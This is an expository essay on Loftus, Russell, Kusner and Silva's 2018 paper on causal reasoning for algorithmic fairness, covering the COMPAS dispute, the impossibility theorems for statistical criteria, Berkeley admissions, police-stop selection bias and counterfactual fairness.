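# "Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness" (Loftus, Russell, Kusner and Silva, 2018) and the limits of statistical fairness criteria

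## The statistical criteria and the proof that they conflict

Algorithmic fairness is the study of when computer predictions about people treat them fairly. Banks use such predictions to decide on loans, and courts to decide on bail. The field draws on statistics, computer science, law and philosophy, and much of its early work looked for fairness tests in the form of equations. To apply such a test, an auditor splits the records of a program's predictions and the actual outcomes by race or sex, then checks whether certain rates match between the groups.

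In *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, posted on 15 May 2018, Joshua Loftus, Chris Russell, Matt Kusner and Ricardo Silva argued against relying on statistical criteria alone. Loftus, a statistician, was then at New York University and later became an assistant professor at the London School of Economics, according to LSE's staff page *Dr Joshua Loftus*. The paper argued that the fairness of a prediction depends on what caused what in producing the data, and by which route. Rates computed from the data do not settle this, so the researchers asked the builders of predictive systems to write down their causal assumptions where others can criticise them. A year earlier, the same four had published *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), which proposed a causal criterion and objected that purely probabilistic criteria cannot address how unfairness occurs.

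### The COMPAS dispute

The standard example in this literature is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a Northpointe program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that race is not among its inputs. Three symbols are enough to describe the dispute over COMPAS. A is the protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which decisions should not wrongly depend; here it is race. Y is the outcome, here whether the defendant reoffends. Ŷ ("Y-hat") is the prediction of Y.

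In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, an audit that matched the COMPAS scores of people in Broward County, Florida, with their later criminal records. The audit counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and treated every score above 4, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

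| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share with a new arrest among higher scores | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share with a higher score among people who did not reoffend. It was 805 out of 1,795 for Black defendants and 349 out of 1,488 for white defendants. The false negative rate is the share with a low score among people who reoffended. The differences in both rates disadvantaged Black defendants, and ProPublica concluded that the score was biased.

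Northpointe replied that this was the wrong comparison and that the relevant one was the chance of a new arrest among defendants with higher scores (the last row of the table). That chance was roughly the same across groups, so the company denied that it discriminated.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had made a mistake in assembling its dataset, which inflated the two-year reoffending rate to 45.1% when the correct figure was 36.2%. Correcting the mistake does not settle the dispute for either side. It changes predictive values like those in the last row but hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the gap that ProPublica reported remains.

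### Three criteria

Each side appealed to a statistical criterion, a test that uses only how often the combinations of A, Y, Ŷ and the other recorded features occur. In the formulas below, P(… | …) is the probability of what comes before the bar among people who match what comes after it. The letters a and a′ are two values of the protected attribute, and each equation must hold for every value y.

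**Demographic parity** requires that each group receive each prediction at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ = y | A = a′)

COMPAS is far from demographic parity. By ProPublica's counts, 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants had a higher score. Few people wanted to hold COMPAS to that standard. The criterion has an obvious appeal in hiring or university admissions, but it ignores Y. Loftus and colleagues also note that meeting it can require treating otherwise very similar people differently, which the law in some cases prohibits.

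**Equalized odds** requires that, among people with the same true outcome, each group receive each prediction at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = y | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = y | A = a′, Y = y)

For a yes-or-no prediction this comes to equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. It is the criterion behind ProPublica's complaint.

**Calibration** swaps the places of Y and Ŷ. Among people who received the same prediction or score, the outcome should occur equally often in each group:

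P(Y = y | A = a, Ŷ = y) = P(Y = y | A = a′, Ŷ = y)

For yes-or-no predictions, the "yes" half of this condition is called predictive parity, and Northpointe used it to defend COMPAS. Equalized odds and calibration have similar formulas, but they can conflict even in a better program.

### The conflict for scores

Two proofs show that the statistical criteria conflict. They concern different kinds of prediction and use different conditions, although people often cite them together as "the impossibility theorem".

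Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, studied scores that a user reads as probabilities. Their version of calibration, *calibration within groups*, requires that 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 reoffend, which is stricter than requiring only that the rate be the same in both groups. *Balance for the negative class* requires that people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and *balance for the positive class* requires the same for people who do. They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if perfect prediction is possible or the groups have the same base rate, the share of a group for whom the outcome occurs.

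A few lines of algebra give the reason. Let p be a group's base rate, s₁ the average score of its members who reoffend, and s₀ the average score of those who do not. Calibration within groups makes the average score of the whole group equal to p, so

p = p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀

which rearranges to p × (1 − s₁) = (1 − p) × s₀. The two balance conditions force the same s₁ and s₀ on both groups. But for given values of s₁ and s₀ the equation has a single solution for p, unless s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0. So if the base rates differ, everyone who will reoffend must have a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0.

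Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can approximately meet all three conditions only if base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect. This constraint applies however the score is produced, even if a panel of judges writes down the probabilities. Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible, but they do not guarantee that a score will meet them or that a score that does will be useful. For example, a score that assigns everyone the base rate would meet all three conditions but be useless.

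### The conflict for yes-or-no predictions

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, worked with a cut-off: above it a defendant counts as high risk, below it as low risk. Four quantities describe how such a rule performs in a group. The base rate is p again. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as high risk who do reoffend. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. They obey the equation

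FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This relation follows from the definitions and holds for any table of counts in which at least one flag is correct. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must in general differ.

For example, a rule might have a PPV of 75% and an FNR of 40% in two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 50% and 20%. In the high-rate group, 500 people reoffend, of whom the rule misses 200 and flags 300. Since 75% of its flags are correct, it flags 400 people in total, 100 of them wrongly. The false positive rate is therefore 20%, or 100 of the 500 people who do not reoffend. In the low-rate group, 200 people reoffend and the rule flags 120 of them. It flags 160 people in total, 40 of them wrongly, so the false positive rate is 5%, or 40 of the 800 who do not reoffend. Someone who does not reoffend is four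 times as likely to be flagged in the high-rate group, even though a flag is equally reliable in both groups and the rule misses the same share of reoffenders in each.

In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Chouldechova found that the score was approximately calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at any cut-off of 4 or higher. Because the base rates differed and the score satisfied predictive parity, some imbalance in its error rates was unavoidable.

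The exceptions are again equal base rates and perfect prediction, plus the case where PPV is exactly 1, which makes the right-hand side zero for any p. A rule that never flags anyone wrongly can therefore satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds if it misses the same share of reoffenders in both groups.

The formula that Loftus and colleagues call calibration is closer to Chouldechova's condition than to calibration within groups, because it compares frequencies between groups and does not require a score to equal a probability. It is stricter than predictive parity because it also covers people for whom the prediction is "no". The worked example would fail it, since 400 of the 600 people not flagged in the high-rate group stay out of trouble (67%), compared with 760 of 840 in the low-rate group (90%). The stricter formula also removes the exception for rules without false positives,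 unless they make no false negatives either.

Because the criteria conflict, Chouldechova worked out the consequences of each compromise. Keeping predictive parity while making the false positive rate for Black defendants as low as the rate for white defendants would mean missing around 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend, a large loss of accuracy. Chouldechova thought it preferable, at least in some cases, to let the predictive values differ and equalise the error rates, for instance with a separate cut-off for each group. Unequal error rates also do harm wherever a flag brings a harsher penalty. If a flag adds a year in jail, Black defendants who would not have reoffended spend longer in jail on average than white defendants who would not have reoffended. The difference is one year times the gap in false positive rates, or about eleven weeks using ProPublica's figures.

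### What the theorems leave open

Neither proof ranks the criteria. Kleinberg and colleagues write that they do not mean to recommend how to handle the conflict, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Philosophers have since tried to rank the criteria but have not agreed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Hedden regards calibration within groups as the only statistical criterion that is necessary for fairness, because without it the same score is different evidence about different people. Babic and Johnson King look instead at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, as a sign of whether the decision-maker cares equally about each group. Green and Hu reject the framing and argue that calling a clash of statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". Their objection seems right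 as far as it goes, because the theorems concern rates, and making any of those rates a requirement of fairness takes a further, moral premise.

Neither proof depends on why the base rate is 51% in one group and 39% in the other, or on whether those figures are accurate. ProPublica's data record arrests, and Chouldechova points out that American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, according to FBI figures. If police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, the rates in an audit may be misleading. Loftus and colleagues go further and doubt that either equalized odds or calibration is desirable when A is a cause of Y.

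### The Pokémon Theorem

Perhaps the trouble is that the checklists are too short. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, proved that length is no cure: no finite checklist of statistical criteria can certify that an algorithm is fair. (The name comes from the game's slogan about catching them all.)

The proof assumes two groups whose recorded features have different distributions. A criterion takes some function of a person's features and requires its average to be the same in both groups. For demographic parity, the function is 1 if the program gives that person a "yes" and 0 otherwise. The functions come from a collection rich enough to tell any two different distributions apart, a condition met by using a "characteristic kernel". Each group's distribution can then be represented as a vector, and the difference between the two vectors, δ, is not zero. Each criterion corresponds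 to a direction v, and the groups satisfy it when δ has no component in that direction, ⟨v, δ⟩ = 0. If the groups satisfy every criterion on a list, δ is perpendicular to all of the listed directions. But a nonzero vector cannot be perpendicular to itself, so the direction of δ gives another criterion, which the groups fail.

Unlike the results from 2016 and 2017, this one holds even when base rates are equal. Versions of it also cover error rates and calibration. The older conflicts return once the checklist is infinite and detailed enough to determine the whole distribution of a score. In that case, if base rates differ, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration.

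It is less clear how much this should worry an auditor. The proof relies on counting every difference between the groups' data as possible unfairness, so the criterion missing from the list may be one that nobody has a reason to care about. Matsui Smola and Smola note that a limited family of criteria, such as all linear combinations of d features, needs only d checks. In their experiment on the COMPAS data, the two best-chosen criteria left a remainder too small to measure. Their framework does not cover causal notions of fairness, so the theorem lends some support to the complaint about statistical checklists but none to the claim that a causal model would do better.

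### Causal graphs and interventions

The causal alternative to the statistical criteria requires additional notation. A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. If A is a person's religion and Y is their income, the graph A → Y means that religion directly affects income, perhaps because employers discriminate.

Religion and income can also be associated for other reasons. The region where someone grew up, Z, may influence both, which gives the graph A ← Z → Y. Z is then a common cause, or confounder, and it produces an association even if neither religion nor income affects the other. Or religion may influence which school a person attends, X, and the school may influence income, which gives A → X → Y. Here X is an intermediate variable, and the association is a real effect of religion through schooling.

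An intervention, written do(A = a), sets A to the value a from outside, which differs from observing that A has that value. On the graph, intervening on A deletes every arrow into A and keeps the arrows out of it. In A ← Z → Y, this removes the arrow from Z to A, and setting A has no effect on Y. In A → X → Y, there is no arrow into A to delete, and setting A affects Y through X. A randomised trial physically carries out such an intervention by assigning values of A at random, so that Z no longer affects A.

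Loftus and colleagues illustrate the difference with a graph that has a common cause as well as a direct effect, and with an equation for each variable:

Z = U₁
A = αZ + U₂
Y = βA + γZ + U₃

The U's are unobserved background variables, independent of one another and each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A graph with equations of this kind is a structural causal model. In this example, α, β and γ all equal 1 and A is treated as a number. Among people observed to have A = 2, Z averages 1, because a high A results partly from a high Z, and so Y averages 2 + 1 = 3. Under do(A = 2), A = 2 replaces the second equation, so Z keeps its average of 0 and Y averages 2.

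## Why the data alone cannot settle whether a decision is fair

The difference between observing a variable and intervening on it matters for fairness only if fairness depends on what causes an outcome. Loftus and colleagues start from the premise that it does. They hold that it is unfair for people to experience different outcomes because of factors outside their control, such as their perceived race or place of birth. They argue that designers of systems that affect people should minimise or eliminate the causal influence of these factors on the outcome.

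The premise is close to luck egalitarianism, the view in political philosophy that inequalities are unjust when they come from luck rather than people's own choices. Loftus and colleagues cite G. A. Cohen, Ronald Dworkin and Richard Arneson, along with experiments in which most participants favoured redistribution to make outcomes fairer, depending on how much control people had over those outcomes. The experiments are evidence of what people believe about fairness, but not of whether those beliefs are right.

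No causal model supplies this premise. A graph can represent the claim that race affects a loan decision through income, but calling that effect wrong takes a value judgement. Someone who thinks that a lender owes applicants only an accurate assessment could accept every arrow in the graph and still reject the conclusion. Taken literally, the premise covers more than race and sex. Nobody chooses a talent for mathematics, yet few people would object to a mathematics department that selects for it. A second value judgement is therefore needed to decide which factors outside people's control should count.

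### Berkeley admissions, 1973

If the causes of a disparity matter, the size of the disparity is not enough to judge it by. The paper's first example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In the autumn of 1973 the university admitted 44.3% of the men who applied and 34.6% of the women. But individual departments made the decisions, and within departments the gap largely disappeared. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures for the six largest:

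| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Departments A and B admitted more than 60% of their applicants. About half of the men applied to one of them, but only 7% of the women did. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the combined data shrinks or reverses within the subgroups. Freedman and colleagues calculated that if men and women had applied to the six departments in the same proportions, 39% of the men and 43% of the women would have been admitted. Nearly all of that difference comes from department A, where only 108 women applied, so it is weak evidence of a bias against men.

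The comparison within departments relies on a causal assumption as well as the counts. Suppose that the letters A to F were instead grades that an interviewer had given each applicant. Every number in the table could stay the same, and men and women with the same grade would still be admitted at about the same rate. But the overall gap would now arise because the interviewer gave women lower grades, and a comparison within grades would hide the step at which bias may have entered. The counts alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Loftus and colleagues argue that conditioning on department makes sense only because we understand how department choice is causally related to admission. In their notation the assumed graph is A → X → Y, where A is sex, X is department and Y is admission, possibly with a direct arrow A → Y as well. Comparing applicants within departments is an attempt to isolate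 the direct effect of sex on admission.

Even if there is no direct arrow, the route through X, the choice of department, may be unfair. In the original 1975 analysis, Peter Bickel and his co-authors wrote that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" towards fields that were more crowded and less well funded. Loftus and colleagues accept that applicants had some say in where they applied, but applicants had no say over the gender norms they grew up with or the scarcity of professional role models. Treating the choice of department as free, and the route through it as fair, is in the paper's words "a judgement call", though one that many analysts would make.

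The employer in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) required a high school diploma for better-paid jobs, which excluded Black workers at a higher rate. The causal graph has the same shape as in the previous example, from race through education to the job, but the US Supreme Court held that the requirement was discriminatory because business necessity did not justify it. Some causal criteria allow influence along certain routes and forbid it along others, but someone still has to decide which routes to allow.

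### A hidden common cause

The comparison within departments also assumes that nothing unrecorded influences both where people apply and whether they get in. The statistician William Kruskal objected to this assumption in an exchange with Bickel in the 1970s, giving state of residence as an example of such an influence.

Academic preparation could have the same effect. Suppose half the men and half the women are well prepared for a department. Men apply whether or not they are well prepared, but women apply only if they are. The department admits 60% of well-prepared men, 20% of the other men and 40% of well-prepared women. It therefore admits 40% of its male applicants and 40% of its female applicants, even though a well-prepared woman is less likely to be admitted than a well-prepared man.

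Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, asked what the figures can show once such a common cause is possible. Their test uses inequalities that the computer scientist Judea Pearl derived in 1995. Suppose that sex has no direct effect on admission. Then each person would get the same answer from department C, if they applied there, whether they were a man or a woman. C would admit some share of all applicants to the university and reject the rest, and these shares would be the same for both sexes. Women who applied to C and got in belong to the first share, and men who applied to C and did not get in belong to the second. The two shares add up to 1, so

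P(X = C, Y = admitted | women) + P(X = C, Y = rejected | men) ≤ 1

The same must hold with the sexes swapped, and for every other department. A violation would mean that sex directly affected admission, provided that sex shares no hidden cause with department or admission and that the records are not a biased sample.

Bhadane and colleagues applied the test to the six largest departments. They drew a million samples from the posterior distribution, which describes the admission patterns that are plausible given the counts, and found no violation of the inequalities. Yet they concluded that fairness is "undecidable" from these data. The inequalities must hold if there is no direct effect, and the researchers proved that any data satisfying them fit some model without a direct arrow. But models with a direct arrow can fit the same data, so the fit does not establish which model is true.

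The table suggests how weak the test is here. Department C comes closest to the limit of 100%. About 4% of all male applicants applied to C and were admitted, and 21% of all female applicants applied to C and were rejected, for a sum of about 26%. Since only 12% of the men and 32% of the women applied to C, the sum could not have exceeded 44% even if C had admitted every man and rejected every woman. The maximum is lower still in the other five departments, so with these application numbers, no admissions policy could have failed the test, however discriminatory it was.

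Bhadane and colleagues also give a formula for the range of direct effects consistent with the data. For department C, it implies that being a woman instead of a man could have changed an applicant's chance of admission by anything from −81 to +74 percentage points.

If we could rule out hidden common causes, unequal admission rates within a department would reveal a direct effect of sex, but equal rates would still not prove that there is none. If a committee tosses a coin for each applicant and admits men on heads and women on tails, about half of each group gets in, yet each applicant would have received the opposite decision from the same toss had their sex been different. Bhadane and colleagues give a more formal example of such an effect, though few people would think the coin-toss procedure a grave injustice.

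The reanalysis supports the claim that data alone cannot settle whether a decision is fair, but it also gives reason to doubt how much a causal graph can help. Bickel and his co-authors found no pattern of discrimination by the admissions committees, but that finding depended on there being no hidden common cause. If the graph allows for one, the same counts cannot show whether the committees discriminated.

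### Police stops

The second argument concerns records that leave people out, unlike the Berkeley records, which covered the people who applied. Suppose police search people on the street for drugs, and their records show a higher rate of possession in one racial group. With limited resources, they may use this difference to justify stopping more people from that group, and the new stops then add to the records.

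Loftus and colleagues describe two graphs that could lie behind such records:

- Race → Drugs, with the decision to stop someone unconnected to either. The difference between the groups is real.
- Race → Stopped ← H → Drugs, where H stands for hidden characteristics that the police respond to but do not log. Race and drug possession are unrelated.

The second graph can produce a difference between the groups, as in this example with invented figures. Each group has 1,000 people, half of whom have the hidden trait H. In both groups, 30% of people with H carry drugs and 10% of people without it do, so the overall rate is 20% in each. In group 1, police stop 90% of people with H and 10% of people without it. In group 2, they stop 10% of people whether or not they have H.

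| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People carrying drugs | 200 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| People stopped, with H | 450 | 50 |
| People stopped, without H | 50 | 50 |
| People stopped and carrying drugs | 135 + 5 = 140 | 15 + 5 = 20 |
| Share carrying drugs among those stopped | 28% | 20% |

The recorded drug rates are 28% in group 1 and 20% in group 2, although the groups are identical. People with H make up 90% of the stops in group 1 but only half of those in group 2, so looking only at people the police stopped creates an association between race and H, and through H between race and drugs. Heavier policing can also lower a group's recorded rate. If police stopped 90% of everyone in group 1, and in group 2 stopped 90% of people with H and 10% of the rest, group 1 would have the lower rate.

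Population figures would help a little. An analyst who knew that each group had 1,000 people would see that police stopped half of group 1 and a tenth of group 2, which rules out the first graph as drawn. But the analyst could add an arrow from Race to Stopped and suppose that police chose people at random within each group. The true rates would then be 28% and 20%, with the same records.

If the police stopped everyone, or a random sample from each group, their records would show whether the groups' underlying rates differ. This is the intervention do(Stopped = true), and under it both groups in the example have a rate of 20%. Without it, an analyst has to assume a causal graph. The statistical criteria do not help, because they take the recorded outcomes as given. A program that assigned a risk of 28% to people in group 1 and 20% to people in group 2 would be perfectly calibrated on the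 police records but would overstate the risk for group 1 as a whole.

If both graphs are partly right, so that race has some real effect on possession and the stops distort the measured effect, standard statistical adjustments cannot separate the real effect from the distortion. This also undermines moral arguments about the real effect. People might debate how much control a person has over the poverty that leads to drug use, but they cannot tell from the records how large that effect is.

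### Two scenarios with identical data

Loftus and colleagues illustrate the limits of data with examples, not a general proof. Hardt, Price and Srebro had already given a proof in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), which proposed equalized odds. They constructed two scenarios that seem to differ in fairness but produce the same statistics.

A loan version of the scenarios from Hardt and colleagues has two equally large groups, A = 1 and A = −1, and an outcome Y that is 1 if the applicant repays and −1 if not. In the first scenario, group membership affects repayment, and reliable payers have better financial records, F, so the graph is A → Y → F. The best predictor of repayment is the score A + F, which adds a point to the applicant's record if A = 1 and subtracts a point if A = −1. Hardt and colleagues remark that this looks like profiling.

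In the second scenario, group membership affects wealth, W, and wealth alone determines the chance of repayment. The graph is A → W → Y, and the best score is W. Using it does not seem directly discriminatory.

The two scenarios match because of how the researchers chose the equations. In the first, the odds of repayment are e^(2a) for someone in group a before the lender sees a record. F equals Y plus normally distributed noise with variance 1, so a record of f multiplies the odds by e^(2f). The final odds are

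e^(2a) × e^(2f) = e^(2(a + f))

which depend only on the score a + f. In the second scenario, the odds of repayment for someone with wealth w are e^(2w), and W has the same distribution within each group as A + F has in the first. So group, outcome and score have the same joint distribution in both.

For example, two applicants in the first scenario might both have a record of 0.5 and differ only in their group. The one in group 1 has a score of 1.5 and a 95% chance of repaying, while the one in group −1 has a score of −0.5 and a 27% chance. In the second scenario, the same pair of scores would reflect a difference in wealth.

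The best score violates equalized odds in both scenarios. Subtracting A from it gives a score that satisfies equalized odds in both. In the first scenario, this leaves only the financial record, which seems fair. In the second, it gives equally wealthy applicants from different groups scores that are two points apart, which Hardt and colleagues call "corrective discrimination".

No test that uses only the joint distribution of group, outcome and score can reach different verdicts on the best score in the two scenarios. The impossibility theorems make it necessary to choose among criteria, but here no choice would help, and neither would a new statistic computed from the same distribution. Access to the features adds little, because W can equal A + F in both scenarios. Telling the scenarios apart requires knowing that one column of numbers is wealth and how wealth relates to repayment. The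 result does not establish which scenario is fair, and it does not make statistical tests useless. Hardt and colleagues recommend their criterion for finding possible problems to investigate further. They warn that passing or failing it does not prove a decision fair or unfair.

A year later, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) formalised the difference between the two scenarios in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*. They call a variable *resolving* if the protected attribute influences it in a way that we accept as non-discriminatory. Department choice at Berkeley would be resolving for anyone who regards that choice as free. A predictor shows *unresolved discrimination* if a path of arrows leads to it from the protected attribute without passing through a resolving variable. If wealth is resolving, the best score in the second scenario shows no unresolved discrimination,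 but the corresponding score in the first does, because group membership also reaches it by another path.

They proved that even when we know the joint distribution of the protected attribute, the outcome and the features, and agree on which features are resolving, no statistical criterion can *in general* determine whether the best predictor shows unresolved discrimination. The same is true of the best predictor that satisfies equalized odds. The proof uses the two scenarios from 2016.

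The two graphs normally imply different patterns of independence between the variables, and they produce the same data only because the equations are finely tuned. Causal researchers often exclude such coincidences by assuming *faithfulness*, which means that every independence in the data follows from the graph. With this assumption and some others, researchers can sometimes detect unresolved discrimination from data. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that violations of faithfulness arise naturally when people design predictors. This is convincing for the scores, since the best score is meant to absorb all the information about the outcome that group membership provides, but less convincing for raw features, which nobody designs to have exact independences. Still, faithfulness is an assumption about how causes produce data, so a test that relies on it does not rely on the data alone.

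### Leaving a system alone is also an intervention

Loftus and colleagues argue that imposing a fairness criterion on an algorithm is an intervention on its prediction Ŷ, which affects later decisions and the people subject to them. They argue that choosing not to impose one can also be a deliberate intervention, "albeit one of inaction", so waiting until the causes are clear would not be neutral. In the example of the police stops, continuing to send officers to places based on past records is a policy with its own consequences.

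Loftus and colleagues concede that this is not a strong claim, because any decision can count as an intervention. The criterion itself need not be causal. Someone could choose demographic parity, a statistical criterion, for its expected effects on hiring. But the reason for choosing it would be a causal claim, which others could dispute. Loftus and colleagues hope that fair predictions will help to weaken the causal paths from protected attributes to real outcomes, but they do not claim to have modelled how.

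## The paper's proposal: write down the causal model and build the predictor from it

Even if designers cannot avoid causal assumptions, they can write them down. Loftus and colleagues recommend writing them as equations, then using the equations to decide what information a predictor may use.

### Counterfactuals from equations

The structural causal models introduced earlier have three parts: a set V of observed variables, a set U of background variables with a probability distribution, and a set F of equations, one for each observed variable. The arrows of the graph cannot form a loop. Given the equations, the value of U determines every observed variable, so it can represent a particular person at a particular time.

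For example, let X be an applicant's test score, and let A be 1 for members of a disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else. Suppose that

X = U − 10A

and that U has the same distribution in both groups. U is then the score that a person would get without the disadvantage, which costs ten points. To find out what an applicant with A = 1 and X = 70 would have scored with A = 0, an analyst first infers U from the applicant's records: 70 = U − 10, so U = 80. The analyst then replaces A with 0 and recomputes the score with the same U. The counterfactual score is 80.

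An intervention, do(A = 0), involves no inference about U, so it describes a population instead of a person. Loftus and colleagues consider interventions alone too weak a basis for a fairness criterion because effects on individuals can cancel out across a population, as in the earlier example of admission by coin toss.

### Counterfactual fairness

Write Ŷ(a, U) for the prediction that a person with background variables U would receive if A were a. A predictor is counterfactually fair if

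P(Ŷ(a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for all values of y, x, a and a′. Both sides start from the records of the same person, who really belongs to group a. The left side concerns the prediction for that person as they are, and the right side concerns the prediction if they had belonged to group a′. The formula uses probabilities because the records may leave U uncertain.

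The easiest way to satisfy the formula is to use only inputs that A does not affect, since changing A cannot change them. This gives the following procedure:

1. Postulate a causal graph and equations.
2. Infer U for each person in the training data from their X and A. If several values are possible, draw a sample of them according to their probabilities.
3. Train any ordinary predictor of Y on U and on the observed variables that A does not affect.
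4. For a new applicant, infer U in the same way and average the predictions over its likely values.

In the test-score example, the predictor would rank applicants by U, which is X + 10A. The applicant with A = 1 and X = 70 has U = 80 and outranks an applicant with A = 0 and X = 75, whose U is 75.

This predictor needs A as an input. Deleting the protected attribute from the data would leave the raw score, which still includes the ten-point penalty. *Counterfactual Fairness* gives a similar example from car insurance, in which aggressive drivers prefer red cars and so do members of one race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. Premiums based on a linear regression of accidents on car colour alone would be higher for that race. Adding race to the regression cancels the unfair part of the colour effect. But this works only because race has no effect on accidents in the example. If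 it did, the regression would include that effect too, and the designer would have to extract U first.

An applicant with A = 0 who scores 70 gets a prediction of 70, while one with A = 1 and the same score gets 80. Anyone who thinks equal scores deserve equal treatment will object. *Counterfactual Fairness* replies that the criterion compares each person with themselves, whereas this objection compares two different people who reached the same score from different values of U.

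The paper also applies the method to records of 21,790 students at American law schools, predicting first-year grades from race, sex, college grades and entrance exam scores. It distinguishes three levels of assumption. Level 1 uses only observed variables that A does not affect, but the researchers had none because they believed that race and sex influenced all the scores. At Level 2 they postulated an unobserved variable, "knowledge", that affects college grades, exam scores and first-year grades. At Level 3 they predicted college grades and exam scores from race and sex, and used the differences between the actual and predicted values as the inputs.

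The average error (root mean squared error) was 0.873 with all the data and 0.894 without race and sex. It rose to 0.929 at Level 2 and 0.918 at Level 3. Some loss was to be expected, since accuracy was measured against grades that the researchers themselves considered biased. To check the fairness of the two ordinary predictors, they assumed that the Level 2 model was true and simulated students from it. The experiment therefore shows how the method works, but it is not evidence that the "knowledge" model is correct.

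### A different equation with the same data

Suppose that U is symmetric around 70 and that the true equation for people with A = 1 is X = 130 − U, while everyone else still has X = U. Scores in the disadvantaged group are still symmetric around 60 with the same spread, so the data look the same. Even an experiment that randomly assigned people to groups would give the same results. But a score of 70 in the disadvantaged group now implies U = 60, so the first applicant's counterfactual score is 60 instead of 80, and they fall behind the applicant with 75.

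The new equation is far-fetched, because it means the disadvantage most hurts the people who would otherwise do best, but there are milder versions. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) describes a family of models in which each person has two normally distributed scores, one for each value of A, with some correlation between them. A correlation of 1 corresponds to the original equation, and −1 to the new one. If the correlation is 0.5 and the standard deviation in each group is 10, the first applicant's counterfactual score averages 75, which ties with the other applicant. The correlation cannot be determined from the data, because no one observes both scores for the same person. Records of a later outcome would not help either if that outcome depends only on the actual score and the group.

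Loftus and colleagues accept that such equations are usually impossible to verify, and treat them as explicit assumptions about how unfairness arises, which others can dispute. Some parts of a model are still testable. Suppose a model combines X = U − 10A with the assumption that U has the same distribution in both groups. Adding ten points to every score in the disadvantaged group should then make the two groups' score distributions match. If it doesn't, the model is wrong. Researchers have also proposed ways to work with several doubtful models at once.

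### The dispute over demographic parity

The test that adding ten points should make the distributions match is a test of demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that the connection goes much further and that the causal machinery adds little. They offered one proof for each direction:

- **From counterfactual fairness to parity.** If U is independent of A and a counterfactually fair predictor gets its information from U, its predictions have the same distribution in each group.
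- **From parity to counterfactual fairness.** Take any predictor that satisfies parity and declare its output to be the background variable U. A new predictor that simply returns U is then counterfactually fair.

They also compared six algorithms on the law school data. Three were their versions of the levels from 2017. Two were simple benchmarks that adjust ordinary predictions by group. One matches each group's mean and standard deviation to the whole population's, and the other matches percentiles. The sixth algorithm was an ordinary linear model with no fairness constraint. They checked for parity with a statistical test in which a small p-value is evidence that predictions differ between groups defined by race and sex.

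| Algorithm | Error | p-value in parity test |
|---|---|---|
| "Level 1" | 0.933 | below 0.001 |
| Level 2 | 0.936 | 0.95 |
| Level 3 | 0.908 | below 0.001 |
| Benchmark: mean and standard deviation | 0.919 | 0.98 |
| Benchmark: percentiles | 0.921 | 0.998 |
| Linear model, all data | 0.881 | below 0.001 |

Rosenblatt and Witter concluded that the benchmarks beat all three existing algorithms on fairness, accuracy and efficiency, and reported similar findings on credit data and synthetic health data. On the law school data, the table supports this for Level 2, which satisfied parity but had a larger error. But Level 3 was more accurate than either benchmark and did worse only on parity. The algorithm labelled "Level 1" used everything except race and sex, an approach the 2017 paper had treated as an unfair baseline, so its results are little evidence about the causal method.

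Silva, a co-author of the 2017 and 2018 papers, replied that Level 3 failed because its causal model was wrong, and that this does not count against the definition. This is a fair defence, but a plausible-looking model still failed on the data its designers had chosen to illustrate it.

Rosenblatt and Witter also complained that the three levels ranked a sample of 40 Black men very differently, whereas the benchmarks keep the ordinary model's order within each group. Silva answered that the benchmarks do so by construction, and that methods using different information will naturally disagree when the data are noisy. In Silva's check, the ordinary model's ranking of 40 Black students had little in common with their ranking by actual grades, so preserving the model's ranking has little merit.

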